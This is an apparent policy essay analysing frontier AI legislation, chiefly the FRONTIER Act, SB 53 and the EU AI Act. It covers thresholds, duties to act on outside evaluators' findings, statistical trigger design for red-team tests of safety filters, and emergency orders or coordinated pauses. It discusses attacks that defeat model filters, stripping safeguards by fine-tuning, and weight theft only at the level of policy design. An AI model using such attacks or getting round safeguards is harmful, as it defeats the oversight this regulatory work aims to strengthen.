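The table applies three of these laws to invented companies. Revenue and spending are totals for the past three years.

| Developer | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory: 5 × 10²⁶ operations, $30 billion revenue, $40 billion AI spending | Covered | Full duties | Very large: must answer an IVO |
| Start-up: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, no revenue, $11 billion AI spending | Covered once it offers the model in Europe | Basic duties only | Lowest tier |
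| Foreign developer of a downloadable model: 5 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion revenue, $3 billion AI spending | Covered if it offers the model in Europe | Not covered | Not covered |
| Modifier: adds 10²⁴ operations to another company's model of 2 × 10²⁶ | Probably not covered | Unclear | Unclear |

The established laboratory is the easy case, and any sensible test catches it.

The start-up has spent enough to count as very large, but the bill also requires revenue, so it doesn't even count as large. It therefore needs no framework, auditor or IVO. Such companies exist. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. Dropping the revenue test would close the gap without covering ordinary businesses, since the bill's financial tests apply only to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶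 operations.

The foreign developer falls outside the American laws because its model is too small, not because it is based abroad. The FRONTIER Act applies to any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and making a model available for others to copy counts as deploying it. The Act's text would therefore cover a Chinese company that trained a larger model and let Americans download it.

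Making a foreign developer comply is harder than covering it in the law. A US court can fine a company with no American staff or assets, but it may never collect the money. The EU requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative in Europe, so the Commission has someone to deal with. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register and name contacts, but the contacts don't have to be in the United States. Nobody can recall published weights, so a duty has to apply before publication to be useful. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

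The FRONTIER Act, like SB 53, is ambiguous about whether modifying a frontier model counts as training one. Because the compute total includes the original training run, the modified model has used more than 10²⁶ operations and seems to be a frontier model. But the modifier supplied only half a percent of that compute and could argue that it has not "trained" a frontier model. If that argument fails, a university group that adjusts a large open model on a small budget becomes a frontier developer. If it succeeds, a company could remove another developer's safeguards without having to report to anyone.

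The European Commission's guidelines treat anyone who modifies a model as a provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. This protects small projects, but removing a safeguard takes far less compute. A better rule would cover anyone who releases a modified frontier model after weakening its safeguards or greatly extending its abilities, however much compute they used.

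### Models that a company keeps for itself

Most early rules applied when a company released a model, because that was when the public could misuse it. But the summer's break-ins happened during testing. An unreleased model can also have a large effect if staff use it to write code or run research, and thieves can steal its weights. A duty that starts at release gives the company a reason to keep its most capable system in-house longer.

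The FRONTIER Act covers internal use fairly well for the biggest companies. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and must report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule. For very large developers, the IVO's assessments also cover internal use, and the developers must answer those assessments. The government's emergency orders could restrict internal use by a frontier developer of any size.

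Even developers in the lowest tier would have to report losing control of a frontier model. Unlike California's law, the bill doesn't require that anyone be hurt, so the summer's break-ins would probably have qualified. But the start-up in the table could use its model internally for years and publish nothing, because its only regular report is due when it deploys a model. It could hand its research over to a model that no outsider had examined.

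The bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", so a company might also argue that a prototype it never sold meets neither condition. The bill's repeated references to internal use make this argument weak, but a sentence stating that internal use counts would rule it out.

Companies can reasonably object that their researchers produce too many versions of a model to commission an outside assessment of each. A legislature could have the duty begin when a model gets access to the internet or to important internal systems, or when its use spreads beyond a small test team.

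### Thresholds that can only rise

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary has to review the thresholds at least every two years and may raise but not lower them. The Under Secretary must also set them at the level that best captures developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms and hardware, but can't do so if that would mean lowering them.

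This matters because training keeps getting more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in July 2026 would take an eighth as many two years later, only slightly more than Europe's threshold, and a sixty-fourth as many after four years. Even at the slow end of their estimate, a halving every 14 months, the compute needed would fall by more than two-thirds in two years. They measured how well models predict text, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities might change at a different rate.

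The leading laboratories would probably stay above the threshold, because they tend to use better methods to train stronger models rather than cheaper ones. Companies trailing them would fall below it and no longer be covered. By 2028, a developer could match the frontier models of 2026, some of which needed extra safeguards, without counting as a frontier developer.

One argument for letting thresholds rise is that, as computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross 10²⁶ with models that are ordinary by then, and evaluators would waste time on them. Businesses have good reason to want Congress, not an official, to decide when the law covers new companies, but Congress may take years to act. It could set a range in advance, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁷, and let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold within that range, with notice. The European Commission can already raise or lower Europe's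 threshold, subject to objection by the European Parliament and member states. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year, but legislators have to enact them.

### Whether to spare small developers

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, argued that it should cover only the few companies building the most powerful models and leave smaller innovators free to build, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An audit that costs Google almost nothing could take up much of a small company's year. High fixed costs would protect incumbents from new competitors. It also makes sense to send scarce evaluators first to the companies with the most capable models and the most users.

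These are good reasons not to regulate every start-up, but the compute test already exempts nearly all of them. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at a realistic 40% of its peak speed. Reaching 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips reduce the bill, but not to an amount a very small company could afford. The money tests therefore add exemptions only for companies that have already trained, or begun training, a model at the scale that worried Congress.

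Among those companies, a small developer's model can be as dangerous as a large developer's. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is as useful to that person whether its developer has 50 employees or 50,000, and a model protected by a small security team may be easier to steal. AP reported that AVERI supports requiring audits for all frontier developers. That would probably strain the supply of evaluators at first, but a legislature could phase the audits in or pay government testers to examine the smaller companies.

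Size is a poor basis for deciding whether a company has to act on an evaluation's result, though it is a sensible basis for deciding how often the company reports and who pays for the evaluation. Under the July text, a developer with $6 billion in revenue over three years would have to respond if an evaluator found that its filter failed in 30 of 100 attempts, but a developer with $4 billion would not have to respond to the same finding about the same filter.

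## Writing the duty to act on a finding

The FRONTIER Act would penalize a very large developer up to $1 million a day for never answering its evaluator, but it has no express rule requiring a developer that answers on time to fix anything. A legislature could add that requirement in a sentence or two, though a stronger duty raises two problems. Courts limit the power a private evaluator can hold over another company, and whether a release goes ahead shouldn't depend on which evaluator ran the test.

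### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

Under the July text before the US House of Representatives, a very large developer's licensed outside evaluator (IVO) must use each regular report to name any failure found and recommend the corrective action needed. The IVO sends the report to the company and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company can't keep a bad result from the government, and all parties then have deadlines to meet.

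| Step | Regular report | New information |
|---|---|---|
| The IVO reports to the company and the government | At least every six months | Within 7 days of concluding that its earlier view no longer holds |
| The company tells the IVO what it has done or will do | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
| The IVO gives an opinion on whether that is adequate | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| The company reports to the Under Secretary | By day 30 | By day 21 |

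The faster cycle starts when the IVO learns something that changes its view. It may decide that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, that its recommended repairs would no longer be enough, or that something the company told the government is no longer accurate. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time, including one to check whether the company made the recommended repairs.

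This procedure is better than any developer has promised voluntarily, because it sets deadlines and has someone other than the company judge the company's answer. But on the regular cycle, the bill expressly requires the company to send the government only the IVO's opinion of the company's plan, while on the faster cycle the company must send the plan too. The difference looks like an oversight, and the Under Secretary could correct it by regulation.

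The public would see less. The company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's regular report within 30 days, but it doesn't have to publish its own answer or the IVO's opinion of that answer. A reader could learn that the filter failed but not what the company proposed to do about it.

### Replying without repairing

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that a model's safety filter failed in 30 of 100 attempts, and recommends that the company rebuild the filter before release. On 15 March the company replies that it will monitor accounts instead, and releases the model the same day. On 22 March the IVO writes that monitoring is inadequate. The government receives that opinion by 31 March, and the company has met every deadline.

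Under the bill's penalty clause, a very large developer faces a penalty if it fails to retain an IVO, give it access, answer its reports, undergo extra assessments or publish results, or if it makes a material misrepresentation in its report to the government. None of these provisions requires it to carry out a recommended action. It doesn't have to explain a refusal either. The bill requires it to state only what it "has taken or intends to take to implement" the recommendations, so a company that intends to do nothing could presumably say so.

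A government lawyer could argue that the bill implies a duty to take corrective action, because it states that the "corrective action obligations under this section" extend to internal use. But the bill never sets out those obligations, and a judge would probably want clearer wording before imposing a daily penalty of $1 million.

The rules on IVO licences also count against the government. An IVO normally loses its licence if the models it verified turn out to be too dangerous, but keeps it if it recommended adequate repairs and the developer failed to make them. The drafters evidently foresaw that a developer might ignore its evaluator, and they protected the evaluator but did not penalise the developer.

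Officials might try to fill the gap by regulation. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". In context, the phrase more naturally describes an IVO that must correct its own work or lose its licence, though read alone it could cover a developer that has to make repairs. It appears in a list of rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and only IVOs hold licences. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also lists the clause among the IVO rules. The sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls the rulemaking power "narrow" and mentions no duty to make repairs.

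Even if a court accepted the broader reading, a company that broke one of these regulations might owe no penalty, because the penalty clause doesn't mention them. The Under Secretary also couldn't count on a court accepting that reading, because courts no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024).

A better option is for the Under Secretary to make it a minimum requirement of safety frameworks that every very large developer promise to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A developer that broke this promise would violate the Act and face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company would object that this creates a duty Congress chose to leave out, and it might win, so Congress would do better to write the duty itself.

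Congress could require a company to repair what its evaluator finds without specifying the repair. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, argues that today's technical criteria will soon be out of date, so the law should license private experts to make the judgements and let the Commerce Department intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That is a good reason to keep technical standards out of the statute, but Congress can do so without leaving out the duty to repair.

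King's division of labour also leaves a wide range of findings that nobody can act on. A filter that fails 30 times in 100 is a serious weakness, but it may not amount to the imminent catastrophe that the Secretary of Commerce would have to find before issuing an emergency order. Even in an imminent catastrophe, the Secretary wouldn't have to issue an order, as the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) points out.

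*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology included mandatory repair among the tools that outside testing needs to change what companies do. OpenAI supports the bill, which would cover the company. This suggests that at least one large developer can accept a duty to reply.

### Duties to reply in other fields

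The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American transport accidents but cannot order anyone to fix what it finds. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt each recommendation the Board sends in full, in part or not at all. The Secretary must give a timetable for anything the department will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The Board publishes these answers. For airline safety, the Secretary also tells Congress every year which recommendations the department has refused or not finished adopting, and explains any missed dates.

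In 2025 the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptably resolved and nine as unacceptable, according to its *Safety Recommendations* (2026), so 88% of these closures were acceptable. An older AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, gave a long-run success rate of almost 82%. These rates are high, but both include recommendations to companies and others whom the Secretary's duty to reply does not cover, and the 2025 figure leaves out every recommendation that is still open.

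Open recommendations can matter a great deal. A midair collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Secretary acted on them immediately, according to the Board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The Board's final report, a year after the crash, made 50 recommendations. Six months later, its chair was still pressing for action on open ones (*Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, 2026).

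The railway regulator, part of the same department, had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis reported in Trains.com's *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). Those 81 may not be representative of all the Board's recommendations to the regulator. Still, a legal duty to reply seems to be followed by quick action from some recipients and almost none from others.

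The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at American nuclear weapons sites, has a stronger statute. The Secretary of Energy normally has 45 days to accept or reject a recommendation. If the Secretary rejects it, the Board can reaffirm it and force a final decision, which the Secretary must explain to Congress. If the Secretary accepts it, the department must write an implementation plan and normally complete it within a year, or tell Congress why it needs longer. The department has accepted most of the Board's recommendations, at least in part. An AI statute could usefully copy this approach by requiring developers who accept a recommendation to finish the work.

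English coroners can also demand a reply from private companies. When an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner has to report the concern to whoever could act on it. The recipient has 56 days to say what it will do and when, or to explain why it will do nothing. The coroner leaves the remedy to the recipient. Recipients face no penalty for ignoring the report, and many have done so. In 2025 the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of those that didn't reply. There is no reliable figure for how often recipients fix the problem.

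A developer has less reason to cooperate than most of these recipients. A cabinet secretary who refuses a safety recommendation has to answer to Congress, and doesn't lose revenue by accepting one. A developer that accepts may have to hold back a product while its rivals sell theirs. A duty only to reply would therefore probably achieve a lower rate with AI companies than the NTSB's 88%.

### Four clauses

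The mildest useful clause would make a company explain its refusals and keep to what it accepts:

> Within 14 days of receiving a finding, the developer shall state whether it will carry out each recommended action and by what date. If it refuses an action, it shall give reasons and describe what it will do instead. The developer shall publish its answer within 30 days and shall complete every action it accepts by the date it gave.

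In the example, the company could still release on 15 March, but it would have to argue publicly that monitoring accounts is as good as a working filter. If it promised to rebuild the filter by June and didn't, it would break the law. Companies might accept less because acceptance binds them. The reasons they give can also become boilerplate, as they do in corporate governance statements. The clause suits findings that depend heavily on judgement, such as a report that the safety team lacks authority.

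A stronger clause would make repair the default:

> The developer shall complete each recommended action within 30 days and before releasing the model, unless the regulator excuses the action in writing. The regulator may excuse an action only if the finding is wrong or a different action would reduce the risk at least as much. If the regulator does not decide within ten days of a request, the duty stands and the developer may appeal.

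Under this clause, the company has to repair the filter unless the government excuses it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act nothing happens to the company unless the government acts. A regulator with few staff could still enforce the duty, because it would have to examine only the recommendations that companies dispute. The regulator could also excuse a company from a foolish recommendation. But if it excused every company, the clause would have no effect, so it should have to publish each decision to excuse a company, with its reasons.

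The evaluator could instead decide when the company has done enough:

> The developer shall correct the failure within 30 days and shall not release the model until the evaluator certifies in writing that the failure no longer occurs.

The evaluator who found a flaw is often the best judge of whether the company has fixed it, so the government needs little expertise of its own. But an evaluator could keep asking for more, with or without good reason, while each week of delay cost the company millions of dollars. A company that chose its own evaluator would look for one that certifies fixes easily. The way evaluators are licensed and paid can reduce both dangers, but this clause also raises the hardest legal questions.

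The last option fixes the consequence before anyone runs the test:

> If the prescribed test records more than five successful attacks in 100 attempts, the developer shall not release the model or extend its internal use until the model passes the same test, conducted by a different evaluator.

This is an automatic stop, so the company can dispute only whether the evaluator ran the test properly. Because the rule is rigid, the regulator needs the power to revise a test that measures the danger badly.

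A statute can use more than one of these. It could sensibly tie the automatic stop to a few well-understood measurements, make repair the default for other serious failures, and require an explanation on matters of governance. In every case, the developer has to hold the release until the process is complete.

### Whether a private evaluator may have the last word

American courts have distrusted private power over other businesses since *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck the law down, partly because it gave this power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could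 approve, reject or change them.

A more recent case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), suggests how light the government's supervision can be. A private company estimates how much money a federal telephone subsidy fund needs, and its figures take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme because the company advises and the commission can decide otherwise. The ruling supports a clause that makes an evaluator's recommendation binding unless a regulator excuses the developer. But forecasting a fund's costs is very different from halting one developer's product, and a court might want a regulator to review the finding before it takes effect.

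*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) shows why. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When FINRA tried to expel a brokerage through a fast procedure, a federal appeals court held that it probably couldn't make the expulsion effective before the SEC had a chance to review it, since a brokerage might not survive long enough to appeal. A developer would make the same argument about a stop that lasted through a competitor's launch, although a company with billions in revenue would find it harder to claim that a week's delay threatened its survival.

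Due process also normally requires that a company get notice, the evidence against it and a chance to answer before it loses something valuable, though a government can act first in an emergency if a hearing follows quickly. The decision-maker can't have a direct financial interest in the result. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that Congress couldn't give the passenger railway Amtrak regulatory power over freight railways that compete with it for track. Rubio-Licht describes Elon Musk's suggestion in September that AI companies test each other's models. That arrangement would face the same objection if the tests were binding. An independent evaluator has a much smaller conflict of interest, but it profits from failing a model if it charges for every retest.

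Even a duty to explain has some legal risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of speech, because that part probably violated the companies' freedom of speech. A report on whether a filter works is more factual and less political, so requiring one should be easier to defend.

A similar limit in European Union law comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The authority that ran Europe's coal and steel community had let private bodies manage a scheme for subsidising scrap metal. The European Court of Justice held that the authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its own supervision, but not broad discretion that amounted to making policy. In 2014 the Court let the EU's securities regulator ban some kinds of short selling, because the law set precise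 conditions and courts could review the bans. That regulator is a public agency, so a private evaluator would probably get less latitude.

On this reasoning, an evaluator in Europe could measure how often a filter fails and apply a limit fixed in law, but could not decide how much risk society should accept. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by letting the European Commission appoint experts but make the decision itself. European law lets private bodies certify medical devices before sale, but they must follow detailed legal requirements, and national authorities supervise them.

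The automatic stop is easier to defend than its severity suggests, because the legislature chooses the consequence and the evaluator supplies only a measurement. Repair by default is probably safe if the regulator has a real chance to intervene. The clause requiring the evaluator's certificate is the most vulnerable. A drafter who keeps it should let the company appeal to the regulator within days and require the regulator, not the evaluator, to issue the order that keeps the model off the market.

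### A supervised industry body

Another answer is to put a permanent organisation between the evaluators and the government. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be an American standards body modelled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of its funding, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

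At first, developers would voluntarily share models with the body for up to 30 days before release. Once the body's assessments had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. Hassabis hoped to have the body working by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

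FINRA's legal structure shows how the mature version could work. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. The SEC has to approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and the member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Courts have generally accepted this arrangement because a public agency can overrule the private body at each stage.

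In the invented case, a statute would require every frontier developer to join the body. The body would propose a test for safety filters and a limit of five failures in 100, and the Commerce Department would approve both after public comment. If an evaluator recorded 30 failures, the body would order the developer to hold the release. The department would have a few days to review the order before it took effect, which should answer the objection in *Alpine*. The developer could then go to court. The evaluator would not have to defend a policy about acceptable risk, because the body would have proposed it and the government would have approved it.

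The proposal has weaknesses as a duty to act. As long as participation is voluntary, a developer whose model fails the test can release it anyway, and Hassabis sets no date for the compulsory stage. He ties the compulsory test to deployment in the American market, so a company whose model failed could keep using it internally. He also doesn't say that the body could order a repair, though developers would work with it on critical vulnerabilities that appear after release.

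FINRA may also be a poor guide because it oversees more than 3,000 firms, while frontier AI has only a handful. A body that gets most of its money from five companies risks losing much of its budget if it angers one of them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They want funding from outside the industry to cover the writing of standards. They would also put companies' funding and model access into the same multiyear agreements, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

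Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body. The White House accord later that month relies instead on each company's own auditor and board.

### Triggers that two evaluators would apply alike

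Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO recommends whatever is necessary to make risk mitigation "acceptable", which the bill defines as enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent evaluators could easily disagree about whether, for example, the prospect of faster drug discovery justifies a small chance of disaster. The definition is adequate for recommendations that a regulator then reviews, but it is much too vague for a rule that stops a release automatically.

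Developers' own thresholds have the same problem. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points out that with different thresholds, one laboratory could pause a model while another cleared a nearly identical one. Ayobami proposes that regulators define each risk level by a list of tasks and attach a fixed action to it. For example, a model would reach the third of four autonomy levels if it let a research team produce leading AI capabilities more than twice as fast as a team without it. The developer couldn't release that model without adequate safeguards. At the fourth level, the developer would have to stop developing the model until it had adequate safeguards.

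The list is clearly better than terms like "significant uplift", which Meta's framework has used. But Ayobami also counts any unlisted task of equal complexity or consequence, which brings back disagreement over what qualifies. That catch-all is sensible for deciding when to investigate, but the regulator should add a new task to the list before it can trigger an automatic stop.

Bank regulation offers a precedent for common tests. Before the 2008 crisis, as Ayobami recounts, American banks designed the imaginary recessions they used to test their own finances. The Federal Reserve then began supplying the scenarios, but banks could still estimate the losses with their own models. An AI regulator could likewise supply the attack methods and harmful requests, and let developers choose how to build their safeguards.

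A numerical limit alone doesn't guarantee that evaluators will agree, because chance affects every test. Suppose attacks succeed against a filter exactly 5% of the time, and the rule stops a release after more than five successes in 100 attempts. If each attempt is independent, an evaluator will record more than five successes about 38% of the time. Two evaluators who each run the test perfectly will then reach the same result only about 53% of the time. At a true rate of 30% they would practically always agree, so the problem only affects filters near the limit. Developers will produce many of those, since they have little reason to make a filter much better than the law requires.

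More attempts make the test more reliable. If the true rate is 8% and the limit is 5%, a test with 100 attempts wrongly passes the filter about 18% of the time. With 500 attempts, it does so less than 1% of the time. But no sample is large enough to show that a filter with a true rate of exactly 5% is above or below the limit.

Adding a middle band between pass and fail would prevent most contradictory results. With 500 attempts to get past the filter, the rule could pass it after 15 or fewer successes, stop the release after more than 25, and require a larger second test for anything in between. Two evaluators testing the same filter would then reach opposite results at most about 3% of the time. Companies will treat the middle band as a pass unless the rule delays release until the second test is complete.

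Drafters also have to decide whether the company must prove that its failure rate is below the limit or the evaluator must prove that it is above. Suppose the limit is 5% and the evaluator makes 100 attempts to cause a failure. The company can show with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 5% only if at most one attempt succeeds, and the evaluator can show with the same confidence that it is above 5% only if at least ten do. If two to nine attempts succeed, neither can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

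These calculations assume that attempts are independent, and real attacks often aren't. Someone who finds one phrase that defeats the filter can succeed every time afterwards, while a less skilled attacker might fail 100 times. The trigger therefore has to fix how hard the evaluator tries and what counts as success. A definition for the invented case might read:

> An evaluator shall test the version of the model that the developer intends to release, with its intended safeguards, on 500 requests drawn at random from the regulator's confidential list. Before the test, a team of three specialists shall have 120 hours in total to develop methods of attack, with the same access as a paying customer. An attempt succeeds if two graders, working separately and without knowing which developer made the model, agree that the answer would materially help with the prohibited task. If the graders disagree,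 a third decides.

Each detail removes a way for evaluators to differ or for a company to contest the result. A confidential list makes it harder to train the model on the test, and Hassabis also wants the standards body to develop tests that laboratories haven't seen. With the team and hours fixed, a company can't blame a bad result on an unusually determined attacker. But a real attacker with more time may succeed where the evaluator failed, so a method that reliably defeats the filter should trigger a duty to repair whenever anyone finds it, even if the model has passed the test.

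Tests also go out of date as models improve, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. They would rather certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring than a single result. Processes make good triggers in one respect, because two evaluators will rarely disagree about whether a company ran a required test or gave the access it owed. But a company can follow an excellent process and still have a filter that fails. A statute could use both processes and results as triggers, and give a missed test the same consequence as a failed one so that a company gains nothing by skipping it.

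Before giving a trigger legal force, the regulator could have two evaluators separately apply a draft of it to the same 20 models, including some whose safeguards the regulator had deliberately weakened. It could then publish how often the evaluators agreed. If they reached opposite results on four of the 20, the trigger would be too unreliable to stop a release, but it could still oblige a company to explain itself.

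## Delaying, suspending or withdrawing a model

A finding that a safeguard fails can justify anything from a two-week delay to a halt in training, and American law has no settled procedure for choosing among these responses. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress designed for other purposes, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The FRONTIER Act would create an emergency order with deadlines, a hearing and an expiry date, but only for imminent dangers.

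### From a later release to a halt in training

Delaying a release is the mildest measure, because nobody loses anything they already have. It gives engineers time to repair a filter and evaluators time to finish their tests. But during the delay, thieves can still steal the model and the company's own staff can still use it.

Releasing the model only to vetted users preserves some of its benefits. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, power grid operators can use it to repair their own systems before attackers get a similar model. Restricting access fails if the vetting misses a malicious user or an attacker steals a vetted user's password.

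A developer can also disable one capability and leave the rest of the model running. Within hours, it can cut off the model's internet access or its ability to run code, because the software that provides these is on servers the company or its partners control. Making the model refuse a subject is less dependable, since a filter used for this can fail 30 times in 100.

Withdrawal ends all public access to a model. It works quickly when the model runs only on computers belonging to the company or its partners, but it can't recover answers that users have already saved. Businesses that built products on the model have to find another one, perhaps overnight.

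Ending internal use of a model goes further than withdrawing it from the public, because the company can still use a withdrawn model to write code and run experiments. The break-ins of summer 2026 all happened during testing, so withdrawing a product would not have prevented them. Compliance is also harder to check, because customers notice at once when a public model disappears, but only someone who can read the company's computing logs would notice staff still using it.

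Halting training can stop a model from becoming more capable before anyone knows what it can do. The company can save the unfinished model and resume later, so a mistaken halt wastes time and leaves chips idle but doesn't lose the work already done. The company can still use the saved model, so the halt needs to come with a ban on internal use. A halt also doesn't protect people exposed to an earlier version that is already on sale. A regulator should therefore choose the measure that fits the finding, which won't always be the strongest one.

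None of these measures can recall a model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can copy the file, run it without any connection to the developer, and train away the safeguards. The developer can delete its own download page, and a regulator can press websites and cloud companies to stop hosting copies, though this would hinder casual users more than determined ones. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. But only measures that take effect before publication reliably keep an open model from the public.

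### Two plans from 2023

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its competitors should pause too. The company would pause the relevant work and notify the others, which would pause related work because their models might have the same capability or soon acquire it. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. This deals with the main objection to pausing alone, that it lets a competitor take the lead.

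"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of a scheme in which AI developers pause some of their work when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. In the weakest, each developer decides whether to pause, under pressure from the public. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause under stated conditions. In the third, they hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

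In practice, developers have not moved much beyond the weakest version. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company made promises only about its own conduct, and OpenAI and Anthropic each chose how long to pause training in the summer of 2026. METR now works inside both companies, so the shared auditor partly exists, but neither company appears to have agreed to stop if the other's model fails. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would name a single developer, so the government would have to issue several orders to pause the industry.

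*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a plan for handling dangers that appear after a model's release, adapted from how security teams respond to computer break-ins: prepare, monitor, act, then recover and learn. Possible corrections include cutting off particular users, limiting how much anyone can use the model, removing features, prohibiting some uses and shutting the model down. The paper recommends that developers keep control over access, assign a team to the task, and warn customers in advance that corrections might interrupt their service. The plan excludes open models because developers could not enforce corrections on them.

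California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would require the same nationally. Neither specifies which corrections a company must be able to make. That omission mattered in June 2026, when the government wanted to restrict two models by users' nationality and Anthropic had no quick way to do it.

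### When rivals agree to pause

Competition law makes the two middle versions of coordinated pausing risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for three months, a customer could sue for triple damages, arguing that the companies had agreed to limit output.

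A safety motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust liability if they agree with each other to pause after a failed test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe. The developers could reply that they were setting a common safety standard and that a short pause leaves plenty of competition. A court might then weigh the benefits, but a company's lawyers would not want to rely on that.

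Antitrust concerns about coordinated pauses are reasonable. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the case ended in a settlement. AI companies could likewise use a pause to keep prices high, or use the notices they send each other to learn about rivals' products.

Each developer could sign its own contract with the same auditor, but a court might still infer an agreement between the developers if each signed only because the others did. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to sue, but private plaintiffs could still do so. The Defense Production Act offers more protection because it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence and gives participants a defence under competition law. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.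 An administration could also use it for an AI pause if it were willing to call the pause a defence matter.

Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by requiring the pause itself, since companies that each obey a statute haven't conspired.

### An emergency order, day by day

Section 8 of the July text before the US House of Representatives would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model. An order could cover all of these activities or only certain users, purposes or means of access, and it could apply only while a stated safeguard was missing. The Secretary could therefore order anything from a delayed release to a halt in training.

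In the example below, a very large developer's licensed evaluator (IVO) concludes on 1 March that a model already on sale poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer waits until the last day allowed to request a hearing.

| Date | What happens | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary | 72 hours after its conclusion |
| 8 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once | None |
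| 18 March | The developer requests a hearing | 10 days after service |
| 17 April | The Secretary decides the developer's challenge | 30 days after the request |
| 20 April | The Secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses on 22 April, day 45 |
| 21 April | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington | The court sets a schedule within 10 days |
| 19 July | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | 90 days after issue |

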